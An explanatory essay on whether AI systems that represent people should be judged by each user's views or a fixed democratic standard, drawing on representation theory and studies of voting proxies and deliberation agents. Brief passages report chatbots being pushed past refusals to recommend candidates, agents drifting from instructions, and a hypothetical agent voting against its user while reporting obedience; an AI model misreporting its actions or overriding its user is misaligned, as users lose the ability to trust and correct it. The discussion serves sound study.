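# Should AI systems that represent people be judged by each user's views or by one democratic standard?

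## The question and the ideas it rests on

Political representation means making people's opinions and interests present in places where the people are not. Most representatives have been humans, such as members of parliament, lobbyists or delegates to a party conference. Systems built on large language models can now do some of this work. An AI representative is an AI system that votes, argues, negotiates or states views on behalf of a person.

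People who use AI systems to represent them disagree about policy and about what a representative owes the person it represents. There are therefore two standards by which such a system could be judged. A user-relative standard is based on the views of the user the system serves, so the same conduct may pass for one user and fail for another. A fixed democratic standard is based on what democracy requires and applies in the same way to every user. The dispute is over which standard should govern, and whether some mixture could.

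### The systems in question

The most literal AI representatives are voting proxies. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposed returning to direct democracy by giving every citizen an AI agent that would process each legislative proposal and vote on it according to its owner's preferences. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, describe agents that would cast shareholders' votes in companies, notify them of each decision and the reasons for it, and let them correct any misreading of their views.

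In other systems, agents discuss an issue before anyone decides. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a platform where an agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of what it learns. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It then contributes an opinion and ranks the candidate group statements, without involving the user at the time.

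Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind with 746 people, who helped to divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Each person went through three procedures: joining the discussion directly, sending an agent that had interviewed them, and giving their input to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. The other members of each group were simulated, so the ratings don't show how people would feel about agents that bargain with the agents of their real neighbours. In a separate experiment of nearly 6,000 discussions, in which all the people were simulated, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its own person's preference when that person told it to write more or to cooperate less. Because the budget was fixed,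 this gain came at the expense of other people's priorities. An agent with these instructions served its own user's wishes better, but might well be rated lower on fairness to the group.

A chatbot that helps someone fill in a ballot is a borderline case of an AI system that represents people, because the person still casts the vote. It counts because it turns the person's stated views into a political choice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, through an hours-long session on his midterm ballot. ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates according to "criteria you choose". That reply reflects both standards, since the limit on telling people how to vote applies to every user, and each user chooses the criteria within that limit.

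### How many people ask chatbots how to vote

So far, few people in the United States ask chatbots for help deciding how to vote. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026 for *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Of those, 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to make their vote choices. Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites another survey that put election-related use of AI at 40%. In a poll of 1,000 US adults for Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

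European figures are somewhat higher. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the May 2026 local elections, and one in seven were open to it. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their October 2025 parliamentary election. The UK's AI Security Institute found that about 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots for political information of any kind around the 2024 general election.

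Whether a chatbot names a candidate depends heavily on how the conversation goes. Just before the 2026 midterms, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users send set questions from their own accounts, and 2 of the 576 answers about whom to vote for gave an outright recommendation. A week after the vote, the team repeated the test with 167 users, this time with the questions in the past tense, and counted 34 recommendations in 616 answers (*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you*, 2026).

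Researchers at Yale University found far higher rates, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). They let about 2,500 weekly chatbot users talk to the systems in their own way, and 36% asked for help in choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The two teams' results probably differ because each Princeton participant sent one question naming one priority, while Yale participants could go back and forth with the chatbot.

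A smaller test fits that reading. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), NPR posed as three New York voters with different politics. All five chatbots at first refused to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, including one in which the voter claimed to be in a hurry, four produced lists to match the voter's stated preferences.

Advice that follows a user's views can still serve the user badly. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that users' stated policy stances were the main influence on chatbots' guidance during Japan's Lower House election of February 2026. Yet left-leaning stances led five models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, a result the researchers traced to the sources the models could access. Erikson writes that Brazil's electoral court took the opposite approach to tailoring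 in March 2026 and banned all chatbot voting advice, even for voters who want it.

### Pitkin's four views of representation

People disagreed about how to judge representatives long before AI. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the test each view implies, and each test has a counterpart for an AI system.

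| View | What it looks at | Test for the representative | Counterpart for an AI representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | Authorisation (how the representative got the position) and accountability (whether the represented can punish or remove it) | None for how well it behaves; only whether it holds the position legitimately and whether sanctions can reach it | Did the user appoint the system, and can the user correct it or switch it off? |
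| Symbolic | What the representative means to the represented | How far the represented accept it | Does the user accept the system as theirs? |
| Descriptive | Resemblance in looks, interests or experience | How accurate the resemblance is | Does the system answer as the user would? |
| Substantive | Action on behalf of the represented and in their interest | How far the outcomes it advances serve their best interests | Do the results serve the user's interests? |

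One system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A proxy might have its owner's permission and trust, predict the owner's votes almost perfectly, and still help pass laws that leave the owner worse off. The satisfaction ratings that Anthis and colleagues collected come close to the symbolic test. The notices and corrections in the shareholder proposal address the formalistic test, which doesn't assess whether the agent voted well. For the substantive test, some theorists equate a person's best interests with the person's expressed preferences, while others apply an objective measure.

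Pitkin thought that people often disagree about what representatives ought to do because they start from different views, and that stating those views explicitly would settle part of the disagreement. But two users who each know exactly which view they hold may still want incompatible things from a system that serves them both.

### Delegates and trustees

The oldest of these debates is about what representatives should do when they disagree with the people they represent. A delegate does what those people say, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what is good for the people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate view with James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, who thought that representatives responsive to a large and varied population offered some protection against faction.

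Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, in a speech to the voters of Bristol after they had elected him to the British parliament. He granted that constituents' wishes should carry great weight and that a representative should always put their interest before his own. But the representative also owed them his judgement, Burke said, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke saw Parliament as the deliberative assembly of one nation, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, and he held that its members had to seek the good of the whole.

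Burke's speech combines two questions that the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld later separated: whose judgement the representative relies on, and whose good the representative aims at. Rehfeld added a third, how far the representative responds to sanctions such as losing the next election. Burke meant to use his own judgement for the nation's good. The term "AI trustee" refers to a system that uses its own judgement for the good of the one person it serves, so it can be as partisan as a delegate.

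Pitkin declined to choose between the two roles, arguing that a representative must act in the represented person's interest while staying responsive to that person's wishes, and that no serious conflict between the two should persist. Developers of AI representatives need a way to test them, and Pitkin's standard is hard to turn into a test. Most have in effect chosen the delegate role. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that research on AI representation usually scores a model against preferences people have expressed, such as survey answers. It argues for also studying models that act in people's best interests when these differ from their immediate preferences.

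### Four residents and one assistant

In a hypothetical town about to vote on closing its main street to cars, four residents use the same AI assistant. Ana wants it to vote as she says. Ben wants it to use better judgement than his. Carl wants it to argue that recent arrivals should lose the right to vote. Dora thinks every assistant in town, not only hers, must give opponents a fair hearing.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both favour the closure, but the assistant concludes from the traffic figures that it would harm them both, and votes no for each of them. The assistant fails both users if it is judged by their policy views, because both wanted a yes. If it is judged by their ideas of what a good representative does, it fails only Ana, who wanted a delegate, since Ben wanted it to act on its own judgment of his interests. So a standard can be relative to the user at two levels. A designer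 who adopts only the level of policy views imposes one idea of representation on everybody, because the assistant must then act as a delegate for Ben too. Dora raises a different difficulty. Her idea of a good representative covers Carl's assistant as well as her own, so adjusting her account alone cannot satisfy it.

The pluralist position holds that different standards of good representation may rightly apply to different users. The substantive position holds that what counts as good representation does not depend on what the represented person wants. A fixed democratic standard is a substantive position that takes its criteria from democracy. One example is a standard built on the three virtues that the political theorist Suzanne Dovi asks of democratic representatives.

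The words "pluralist" and "substantive" have other uses that invite confusion. The "pluralistic agents" of Anthis and colleagues are named for the aim of bringing diverse human perspectives into AI development, and a developer could build such agents and hold them all to a single standard. In political theory, "interest group pluralism" concerns organising shared interests so that groups get equitable representation in policy. The pluralist position is also unrelated to showing a user many viewpoints. Pitkin's "substantive representation" means acting in someone's interest, and a theorist who equates interests with expressed preferences can embrace it while rejecting the substantive position.

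### Neutrality between named things

Neutrality means not favouring some contested views over others, so a claim to be neutral means little until someone names those views. According to NPR, OpenAI has committed to keeping ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral", without specifying which views it means. Princeton CITP needed a more exact definition to measure neutrality, so it had two AI judges rate each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). When ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was switched on, its answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift.

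The scale measures neutrality between two parties. A perfect score of zero would not be evidence that an AI system is neutral between those parties and a third, between closing a street and leaving it open, or between Ana's and Ben's ideas of a representative. Even when the parties are named, neutrality can be uniform, with every user getting the same answer, or reflective, with each user getting an answer that matches their own leaning.

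### How the standards score the assistant for Ana and for Carl

If the assistant votes as Ana tells it to, it meets a user-relative standard at both levels, since the vote matches her view about the street and her view of what representatives are for. It very probably meets a fixed democratic standard too, because carrying out a voter's instruction takes nothing away from anyone else's vote. It could fail the fixed standard only if that standard included a further requirement for every assistant, such as presenting the opposing case to its user before voting, in which case Ana's wish to skip that step would not count.

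Carl asks the assistant to argue for taking the vote away from recent arrivals. Under a user-relative standard, the assistant does well if it makes the strongest case it can, and it fails Carl if it refuses or quietly softens the argument. Under a fixed standard that protects equal political standing, making that case is a failure, and the more persuasive the argument, the worse the failure. Under a fixed standard that protects only open debate, the argument could be acceptable if the newcomers' reply gets a fair hearing. Calling a standard fixed means that Carl and Ana face the same test, but it doesn't specify what the test contains.

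*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that any AI agents that represent voters must apply some decision rule, and doubts that the people whom the rule disfavours could have reason to accept the decisions. If Carl's wishes set the rule for his assistant, it disfavours the newcomers, who never agreed to it, whereas a rule set by a democratic standard disfavours Carl.

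## The case for judging the system by each user's own views

Human representatives almost always serve many people at once. A member of parliament with tens of thousands of constituents has one vote, so she cannot act on the same bill as a delegate for those who want a delegate and as a trustee for the rest. An AI representative can serve one person. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders point out that whole communities today choose one person to represent everybody in them. If every citizen had their own representative, much of the practical reason for a shared standard would disappear, and its supporters would need another reason for it.

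### The argument, premise by premise

The strongest version of the pluralist position has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A representative answers to the person it represents.
2. People reasonably disagree about politics and about what representation requires.
3. Nobody above them has the authority to settle that disagreement for them.
4. So the user's own view should set the test for the user's AI representative.

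The first premise is nearly a truism. A lawyer who takes instructions from the other side has stopped representing her client, however good her advice. The premise matters for AI because a company usually controls the system. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, gives the example of a citizen who asks an agent to file a complaint against the company that built the agent's underlying model. If the agent holds back to protect the company, it is serving the company instead of the citizen.

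Burke held that a representative answers to the whole nation, but he was talking about members of a parliament, whose votes bind people far beyond their own constituencies. An agent that casts one citizen's vote has no more power than that citizen, so it need not be held to the same standard. This argument is weaker for agents that negotiate laws with one another, since their work is more like a parliament's.

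In the second premise, disagreement is reasonable when informed people who argue in good faith still reach different conclusions. Disagreement about closing a street clearly qualifies, as does much of the disagreement about representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four legitimate forms of representation that the political theorist Jane Mansbridge identified in 2003. In promissory representation, politicians keep their campaign promises. In anticipatory representation, they do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. In gyroscopic representation, they follow their own convictions, and voters choose them for those convictions. In surrogate representation, they speak for people outside their districts.

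The first three translate easily into instructions for an AI agent, and a user who chose any of them would not be making an obvious mistake. One user might want the agent to keep to what they agreed at the start. Another might want it to vote in whatever way the user will approve of at the next review. A third might pick an agent with suitable convictions and leave it alone.

The third premise is the most doubtful. AI companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and political theorists disagree among themselves, so neither makes a convincing judge. A democratic legislature is a better candidate, since electoral law binds even voters who dislike it. Brazil's electoral court claimed this kind of authority when it banned chatbot voting advice. The pluralist can answer by narrowing the premise to deny a legislature only the authority to tell Ana whether her agent represented her well.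 That authority doesn't follow from its power to decide which agents can cast ballots and how officials count them.

Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise alone. If nobody above the users has authority, perhaps nobody has any, and there is no standard. The first premise fills this gap. The agent owes its service to the user, so the user is the one entitled to say what good service is. That premise also limits the conclusion, because other people may have complaints of their own when an agent harms them. Because users have different leanings, agents that pass their tests can offer at most reflective neutrality.

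### Rehfeld and Saward on acceptance

Two theories of representation give acceptance the central role that the pluralist needs. Rehfeld's general theory, from 2006, holds that someone is a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one, even if they were not elected and do not behave well. On this theory, a dictator's ambassador represents a country at the United Nations because the other governments accept the ambassador as its representative.

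However, the relevant audience need not include the people represented. For a voting agent, it might be the office that counts the ballots. If that office accepted a ballot from Ana's agent, the agent could be her representative in Rehfeld's sense even if she had never appointed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin has described a similar process outside formal institutions. An audience can make someone an informal representative of a group by treating that person's statements as the group's own, even if the person doesn't know. A town council would give a chatbot this role if it asked the chatbot what recent arrivals think and took the reply as their view, without consulting any of them. So the pluralist has to add to Rehfeld's theory the claim that the user is the audience whose acceptance counts.

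The political theorist Michael Saward comes closer to saying this in *The Representative Claim* (2006), which treats representation as something people claim and audiences accept or reject, rather than as a fact that elections produce. In each claim, a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent. When a developer tells Ben that the assistant stands for his interests, the developer is the maker and the assistant is the subject. The object is the assistant's picture of Ben's interests, and Ben himself is both the referent and the audience.

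A representative's portrayal of people (the object) can differ from the people themselves (the referent). Saward argues that a representative can't directly observe people's interests, because any account of them is selective. He criticises the debate over delegates and trustees for assuming that those interests are already fixed and knowable. In his view, an audience can always "read back" a claim by disputing how it portrays them. For example, he says that Michael Howard's Conservative campaign in the 2005 British election portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and a large part of the electorate didn't accept the portrayal. Representatives can also silence people when their version of those people's voice replaces the people's own.

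In 2006 Saward called his approach more interpretive than normative, so he was not yet judging which representatives were good or legitimate. In a later paper, *Making Representations*, he holds that a representative claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. He adds that political theorists should not impose judgements from outside the relationship. This is very nearly the pluralist's third premise.

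### Whether an accepted representative is a good one

Even under Saward's theory, a representative whom someone accepts may not be a good one. Suppose Ana's assistant votes against her instructions for a year but reports that it followed them. She is delighted with it and accepts it as her representative, even though it is a terrible delegate.

Saward discusses a case that raises a related problem. In 2004 the singer Bono said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice. He admitted that they hadn't asked him to, and hoped they were glad. *Making representations*, a commentary on Saward's work, argues that hoping is not enough. Bono should first consider whether these people could speak for themselves, and then whether he could help them do so. If neither is possible, he should try to find out whether they are happy for him to represent them and with how he portrays them. An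 audience of Western politicians might accept Bono completely even if he had done none of this.

Other critics want firmer standards. Eline Severs and Suzanne Dovi have called for a return to the ethics of representation and the idea of the good representative. Christopher Lord and Johannes Pollak ask how Saward's approach could distinguish legitimate claims from preposterous ones. Saward replies that these critics assume too easily that they can stand outside the practices that produce representation. He gives theorists the more limited job of studying how citizens assess the claims made about them and under what conditions, including who has power over whom.

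The pluralist has a better reply, which separates Ana's acceptance of the agent from her standard for it, that it votes as she says. Her satisfaction is only weak evidence that the agent meets this standard when the agent writes the reports. The pluralist can therefore call the agent bad even though Ana is happy with it, because the test is whether it did what she thinks it should do. An auditor could apply her standard by comparing the agent's votes with her instructions.

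This reply works only if users can find out what their agents did and can correct or dismiss them. Those conditions have to hold for everyone, including a user who says he doesn't care. Saward's phrase "under certain conditions" also brings in requirements of this kind, so even a strong pluralist ends up with a few fixed ones. The concession is small as long as they concern how users come to accept an agent and let each user decide what the agent should do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes one such safeguard on the deliberation platform Habermolt, where each agent returns to its user for revision so that people can change what it says as their views change.

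### Political proxies and automated delegates

Proposals for AI representatives mostly assume, without arguing for it, that the system should be judged by each user's own views. The simplest example is Lavi's *One Person, One Bot*, which proposes a voting agent for every citizen. An AI politician that listened to everybody would need a common rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's. Lavi's agents don't need such a rule, because the weighing happens when the votes are counted.

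Schneier and Sanders describe a political proxy that might know its owner's preferences as well as the owner does, or better. The proxy wouldn't need to ask about a ballot question if the owner's past votes and conversations made the answer clear, but it would ask clarifying questions if it wasn't confident. It could also guess the owner's answer to a new question and then check. The proxy would learn from each correction how often to consult its owner, and the owner would learn how far to trust it. People differ in how many mistakes they will tolerate, so each owner would decide how often the proxy should check. An owner could choose something close to a delegate, which asks constantly, or a more independent agent that rarely asks.

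Schneier and Sanders's more ambitious idea is a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote, consulting their owners on the issues those owners care about most. Ballots could then have hundreds of items and offer more choices than yes or no. People in a permanent local minority would have their own representative, and less affluent citizens, who tend to vote less, could take part more easily if everyone had equal access. Schneier and Sanders also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations. Judging by each user's own views works poorly for these proxies, because a forest or an unborn person has no view about what a good representative does, so someone else has to set the standard.

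Schneier and Sanders are hopeful, but they don't recommend handing everything over to AI proxies. A proxy could misread its owner, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They worry most that citizens who leave the arguing to their proxies would lose the habits that democracy depends on. They say people may end up letting AI help them deliberate and reach consensus, "but nothing more".

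Hall starts from a different problem. Voters have too little time to watch their elected representatives, who are then free to follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests or get lazy. He proposes giving each person a "tireless, automated delegate" that would monitor politics and suggest how to vote, or perhaps make policy alongside human supervisors. It could also do routine tasks, such as following school board meetings, filing comments on proposed regulations and applying for benefits its owner never got around to claiming.

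Free Systems, Hall's research lab, has found several ways such delegates go wrong. Agents given repetitive, grinding tasks more often adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists, a change Hall calls preference drift. In another experiment, an AI system reproduced professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its advice. In *Import AI 451*, Clark (2026) imagined politicians paying for campaigns designed to exploit this weakness.

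Hall proposes experimenting where failure would do little harm, such as in shareholder votes and school board meetings, and building tools that detect when an agent has drifted from its user's instructions. He also wants verifiable guarantees that an agent follows its user and not the company, something close to a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or the manager of a trust, must put the client's interests first. That can require more than obedience, so such a duty is compatible with Ben's trustee as well as Ana's delegate.

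Hall judges an agent by its user's own views. A class he taught at Stanford, described in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, scored each student's agent against that student's votes. But he accepts that faithful agents would not be enough, because somebody must still write the rules for making decisions together. When he asked a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance.

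### The same result as if the user had been there

Unlike these proposals, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly when an agent has represented someone well. Roughly, the agent succeeds if the group's decision procedure leads to a result as good for everyone as the one it would have produced if the person had been there.

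The definition has four parts. Each person has preferences over the possible outcomes and a behaviour, which gives the probability that they take each action or make each statement in each situation. A mechanism, such as a vote count or a mediator who drafts compromises, turns what people do into an outcome. A payoff function scores that outcome for each person.

The researchers consider three ways of comparing the agent with the person:

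- **Matching behaviour.** The agent must act as the person would, with the same probabilities, in every situation. This demands too much, since an agent could choose different words and make the same point. It can also miss something important, because small differences in behaviour may grow over several rounds of discussion.
- **Matching each step.** The agent's behaviour must have the same expected effect as the person's at every stage, however one values the results. The researchers prove that if the mechanism could be anything at all, only an exact clone would pass.
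- **Matching the end result.** The expected payoffs at the end of the whole process must be the same. This is the most permissive comparison, and the one they adopt.

Write π for how the people in the group really behave, and π′ for the same group with one or more agents substituted. The score is then:

representativity(π, π′) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π, E[Q(ω)] under π′ )

Here τ is the mechanism, ω is the outcome, Q is the payoff function and E is the expected value. L measures the difference between the two sets of expected payoffs. A lower "representativity" score is better, despite the name, and zero is perfect. Because the formula takes the maximum, the agent's score is its worst across all the mechanisms and payoff functions considered.

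### An agent that votes the wrong way and passes

Suppose Ana sits on a committee of five that decides whether to close the main street to cars. She and three others would vote yes, and one member would vote no. Ana sends an agent, which votes no. Her payoff is 1 if the street closes and 0 if it stays open.

| Rule for closing the street | With Ana (4 yes, 1 no) | With her agent (3 yes, 2 no) | Difference in her payoff |
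|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Closes | Closes | 0 |
| Four-fifths majority | Closes | Stays open | 1 |

The agent's score depends on which mechanisms the designer includes in the test. If simple majority is the only rule, the agent gets a perfect score even though it voted against its user. If the test also includes the four-fifths rule, the agent gets the worst possible score.

The definition is also lenient in large elections. If 10,000 other people vote, each as likely to choose yes as no, the chance that they split evenly and Ana's vote decides the result is about 0.8%. An agent that always voted against her wishes would lower her expected payoff by only 0.008, so it would look almost perfect. So would everyone else's agent, if each were tested alone. Yet if all the agents voted against their users' wishes, the side with less support would win. Even on the committee of five, two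 agents that wrongly voted no would be enough to keep the street open under simple majority. A fair test therefore has to replace many people with their agents at once, as well as one at a time.

Ana would object that she told the agent to vote yes and it voted no. The definition can cover her objection if the outcome includes the record of who voted for what and her payoff depends on that record. It fits Ben less well, because he wants an agent with better judgement than his, and the benchmark is what would have happened if he had been there himself. An agent that got him a better result would count as deviating from that benchmark. So although the payoffs come from the users, the definition treats representation only as standing in for someone who is absent.

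### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Each group of three to five people received a contested political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Everyone wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator turned the opinions into a draft consensus statement. The participants then wrote critiques of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

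The AI agents replaced people only in writing the critiques. The researchers trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 1,332 of the discussions and tested them on the other 330, which involved different people and questions. An agent wrote each critique using the person's opinion on the question, the draft statement, and the same person's opinions and critiques from other discussions. The person's past views helped far more than demographic details such as age, region and party.

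The researchers then replaced either one participant's critique or everyone's, and ran the mediator again. A separate model estimated how much each person would agree with the new statement. Estimated agreement fell significantly in both conditions with untrained agents, but little or not at all with trained ones.

A second AI model compared the new statements with those based on the real critiques. When a single critique came from an agent, the agent's quality made only a modest difference, with the smaller untrained model scoring 13% below the ceiling. When all the critiques came from agents, the shortfall was 30%, and the larger trained model did notably better than the others. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. Similarly, in the committee vote, bad representation is hard to detect from the outcome unless several representatives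 are bad.

One participant in the experiment supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model made the same point. The smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances of the issue. A bland reply like this might hardly affect the final statement, but it would leave the participant's concern out of the discussion.

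The models are small by 2026 standards, so the results probably understate what current systems could do. A larger limitation is that no participant judged the agents or the statements they helped produce. Jarrett and colleagues write that human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling anything a representative, and that their estimates of agreement are only a proxy for it. They built the agents to simulate group decisions and improve the procedures, and they warn against using them to replace human accountability.

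## The case for one democratic standard

Suppose Carl's assistant argues for his view so well that the town takes the vote away from recent arrivals. The assistant has served Carl perfectly, so comparing its arguments with his views would not reveal the harm to the newcomers. Even *Habermolt*, whose agents work from each user's own views, warns that agents that misrepresent people would harm the legitimacy of democratic processes rather than individual users, perhaps without the affected people noticing. Supporters of a fixed democratic standard want a test that covers such harm, whether or not the user minds it.

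### Three virtues of democratic representatives

In *The Good Representative*, Suzanne Dovi (2007) develops a detailed standard of this kind for human representatives. She argues that citizens should assess them by three virtues: fair-mindedness, critical trust building and good gatekeeping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these virtues concern how fairly and peacefully a representative settles political conflicts, and moral character alone doesn't decide whether someone has them.

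Fair-minded representatives care how policies affect all citizens as well as their own constituents. They care especially about the effect on the legitimacy of democratic institutions, which depends on civic equality. They can still take sides. A councillor might fight hard to close the main street while making sure that shopkeepers who would lose trade can object on the same terms as everyone else.

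Critical trust building means helping citizens govern themselves better, by giving them the resources and developing the skills that full citizenship requires. Dovi sees this as a kind of teaching, which representatives do when they deliberate in public and explain the issues. A councillor may win trust by telling residents she has read the traffic report, but she builds critical trust when she explains it well enough that they could catch her misusing it.

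Dovi argues that good gatekeepers open politics to people outside their own base, including political opponents, the dispossessed and the marginalised. The idea goes back to her article *Preferable descriptive representatives* (2002), where she argued that sharing a group's identity isn't enough to represent it well. Someone elected to speak for a disadvantaged group should also have strong mutual relationships with its dispossessed subgroups. A representative of women who listened only to well-paid professionals would not meet this requirement.

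### Respecting preferences without staying silent about standards

Political theorists typically say little about the standards citizens should use to choose representatives, and some think nobody should state any. The motive is respectable, because telling people what to look for can seem like overriding their preferences. Dovi denies that respecting citizens' preferences requires neutrality between the standards they might use.

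One reconstruction of her argument begins with the difference between having a right to choose and choosing well. An election official must count a vote for a demagogue like any other, but that doesn't mean the voter chose well. A doctor can respect a patient's refusal of treatment and still call it a mistake.

The next step in the argument is that representatives in a democracy are there to help people who disagree resolve their conflicts fairly and peacefully. A representative who makes this harder is doing the job badly, even if every constituent is happy with them.

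Finally, one democratic reason to respect people's preferences is that citizens are equals who share in ruling themselves. A representative that strips some citizens of their standing therefore undermines the reason to respect anyone's preferences, and staying silent about standards does not prevent this.

The argument shows that a democratic standard is compatible with respect for voters, but not that anyone may impose it. Dovi addresses citizens, who can read her book and still vote for the demagogue. A developer who built the three virtues into every assistant would take that choice away, so a pluralist could accept the book as advice to voters and still object to the assistant. To answer this objection, supporters of a fixed standard need to show that the system affects other people in ways its user has no right to authorise. That is plausible for Carl's campaign against the newcomers,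 but much less so for Ana's instruction to vote yes.

Rehfeld raises a different objection in *Democratic Lawmaking and Political Representation*. He denies that representatives have any special obligations because they are representatives. He sees the question of how they should vote as a familiar conflict between democratic authority and substantive justice. On this view, if Carl's assistant acts wrongly, it does so because its campaign treats the newcomers unjustly, and the same campaign would be wrong if Carl ran it himself. Dovi can reply that her subject is democratic representation, which has a function of its own. Both accounts allow an assistant to act wrongly while doing exactly what its user wants, so the disagreement matters less to a developer than it seems.

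### The 2018 exchange over representatives and processes

In a 2018 symposium in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, "The Good Representative 2.0", Dovi and Eline Severs warned that representatives can build careers by putting popular policies ahead of democratic norms. They can gerrymander elections, strengthen extremists or weaken civil liberties while claiming to act for the people. Constituents may approve of all this, so their approval does little to protect democracy.

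Other theorists prefer to judge the conditions under which representation happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach starts from the idea that representatives help create the preferences they respond to. If so, matching those preferences proves little. The political theorist Lisa Disch wants theorists to ask who gets to make claims about citizens, whom the claims target, and what chances people have to respond. This point applies especially to an AI system that talks to its user every day and then measures itself against the user's opinions.

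Karen Celis and Sarah Childs, who contributed to the symposium, shared much of Dovi's ideal but worried that she took the meaning of civic equality too much for granted. They proposed judging the whole process, rather than the representative, by how responsive, inclusive and egalitarian it is. But their criteria are also substantive and don't depend on what each citizen wants.

A process can also look open and still fail. Another contribution examined the Twitter hashtag #solidarityisforwhitewomen, which criticised white women's power to set the feminist agenda. Twitter had no formal gatekeepers, but it gave more visibility to people with more followers, and white feminists' tweets about how they were listening came to dominate the thread. Checking only whether everyone could post would have missed this problem.

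Dovi's *Good Representatives Foster Autonomy* (2018) proposed judging representatives by how they affect the people they represent. Good ones strengthen people's capacity to accept or reject the claims others make on their behalf. This brings Dovi closer to her critics, who also want citizens to be able to judge for themselves, but it makes each representative responsible for helping them do so. It also brings her closer to the pluralist. She and Severs wrote that stating standards doesn't mean applying them in every circumstance, and that citizens keep the right to evaluate representatives on their own terms. The remaining disagreement is about people like Ben, who might be happy for his assistant to make all his political decisions and never explain them.

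### What the virtues could mean for an AI system

Dovi wrote about people, and the checks below extend her account to AI systems in a way she did not propose.

| Virtue | Possible check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-mindedness | Give the system pairs of requests that differ only in whose standing is at stake, such as taking the vote from recent arrivals or from lifelong residents | It helps with one and refuses the other, or ignores the effects on everyone except its user |
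| Critical trust building | Plant errors in some of its reports, and test users' grasp of the issues before and after months of use | Users trust it as much when it is wrong, or become worse at judging for themselves |
| Good gatekeeping | Record whose arguments it reads, answers and passes on | Opponents, or people who have no agent, drop out of the discussion |

The check for critical trust measures whether users trust their agents more when the agents' reports are accurate, whereas an ordinary trust survey measures only how much users trust them. In one such survey, Anthis and colleagues asked people how far they trusted AI representatives to represent individuals, communities, organisations and worldviews, on a scale from complete distrust to complete trust. Suppose one group of users rates its agents 9 out of 10 whether their reports are accurate or contain planted errors, while another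 gives 8 for accurate reports and 4 for faulty ones. If half the reports are faulty, the first group's average is 9 and the second's is 6. The first group's agents would score higher in an ordinary survey, even though only the second group's trust depends on whether the agent deserves it.

Good gatekeeping is harder to apply to AI agents, because they usually hold no office. A politician controls access to something scarce, such as a hearing or a place on the agenda. If Ana's agent ignores the shopkeepers, they can still go to the council themselves. But they would have a problem if the council used one AI system to summarise all the submissions and the system left theirs out. So it makes more sense to expect good gatekeeping from a widely used system, or from the company that runs it, than from one person's agent.

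A fixed standard could also set different rules for different jobs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Andrew Sabl argues that a representative's duties depend on the office. A senator should resist unwise or evil public passions and reconcile competing interests. An organiser presses the interests of a particular class or neighbourhood, though in ways consistent with democracy. An agent that bargains over laws resembles the senator, while one that writes Ben's leaflets about the street resembles the organiser. A designer could hold these agents to different rules and still apply the same rule to every user with the same job for an agent.

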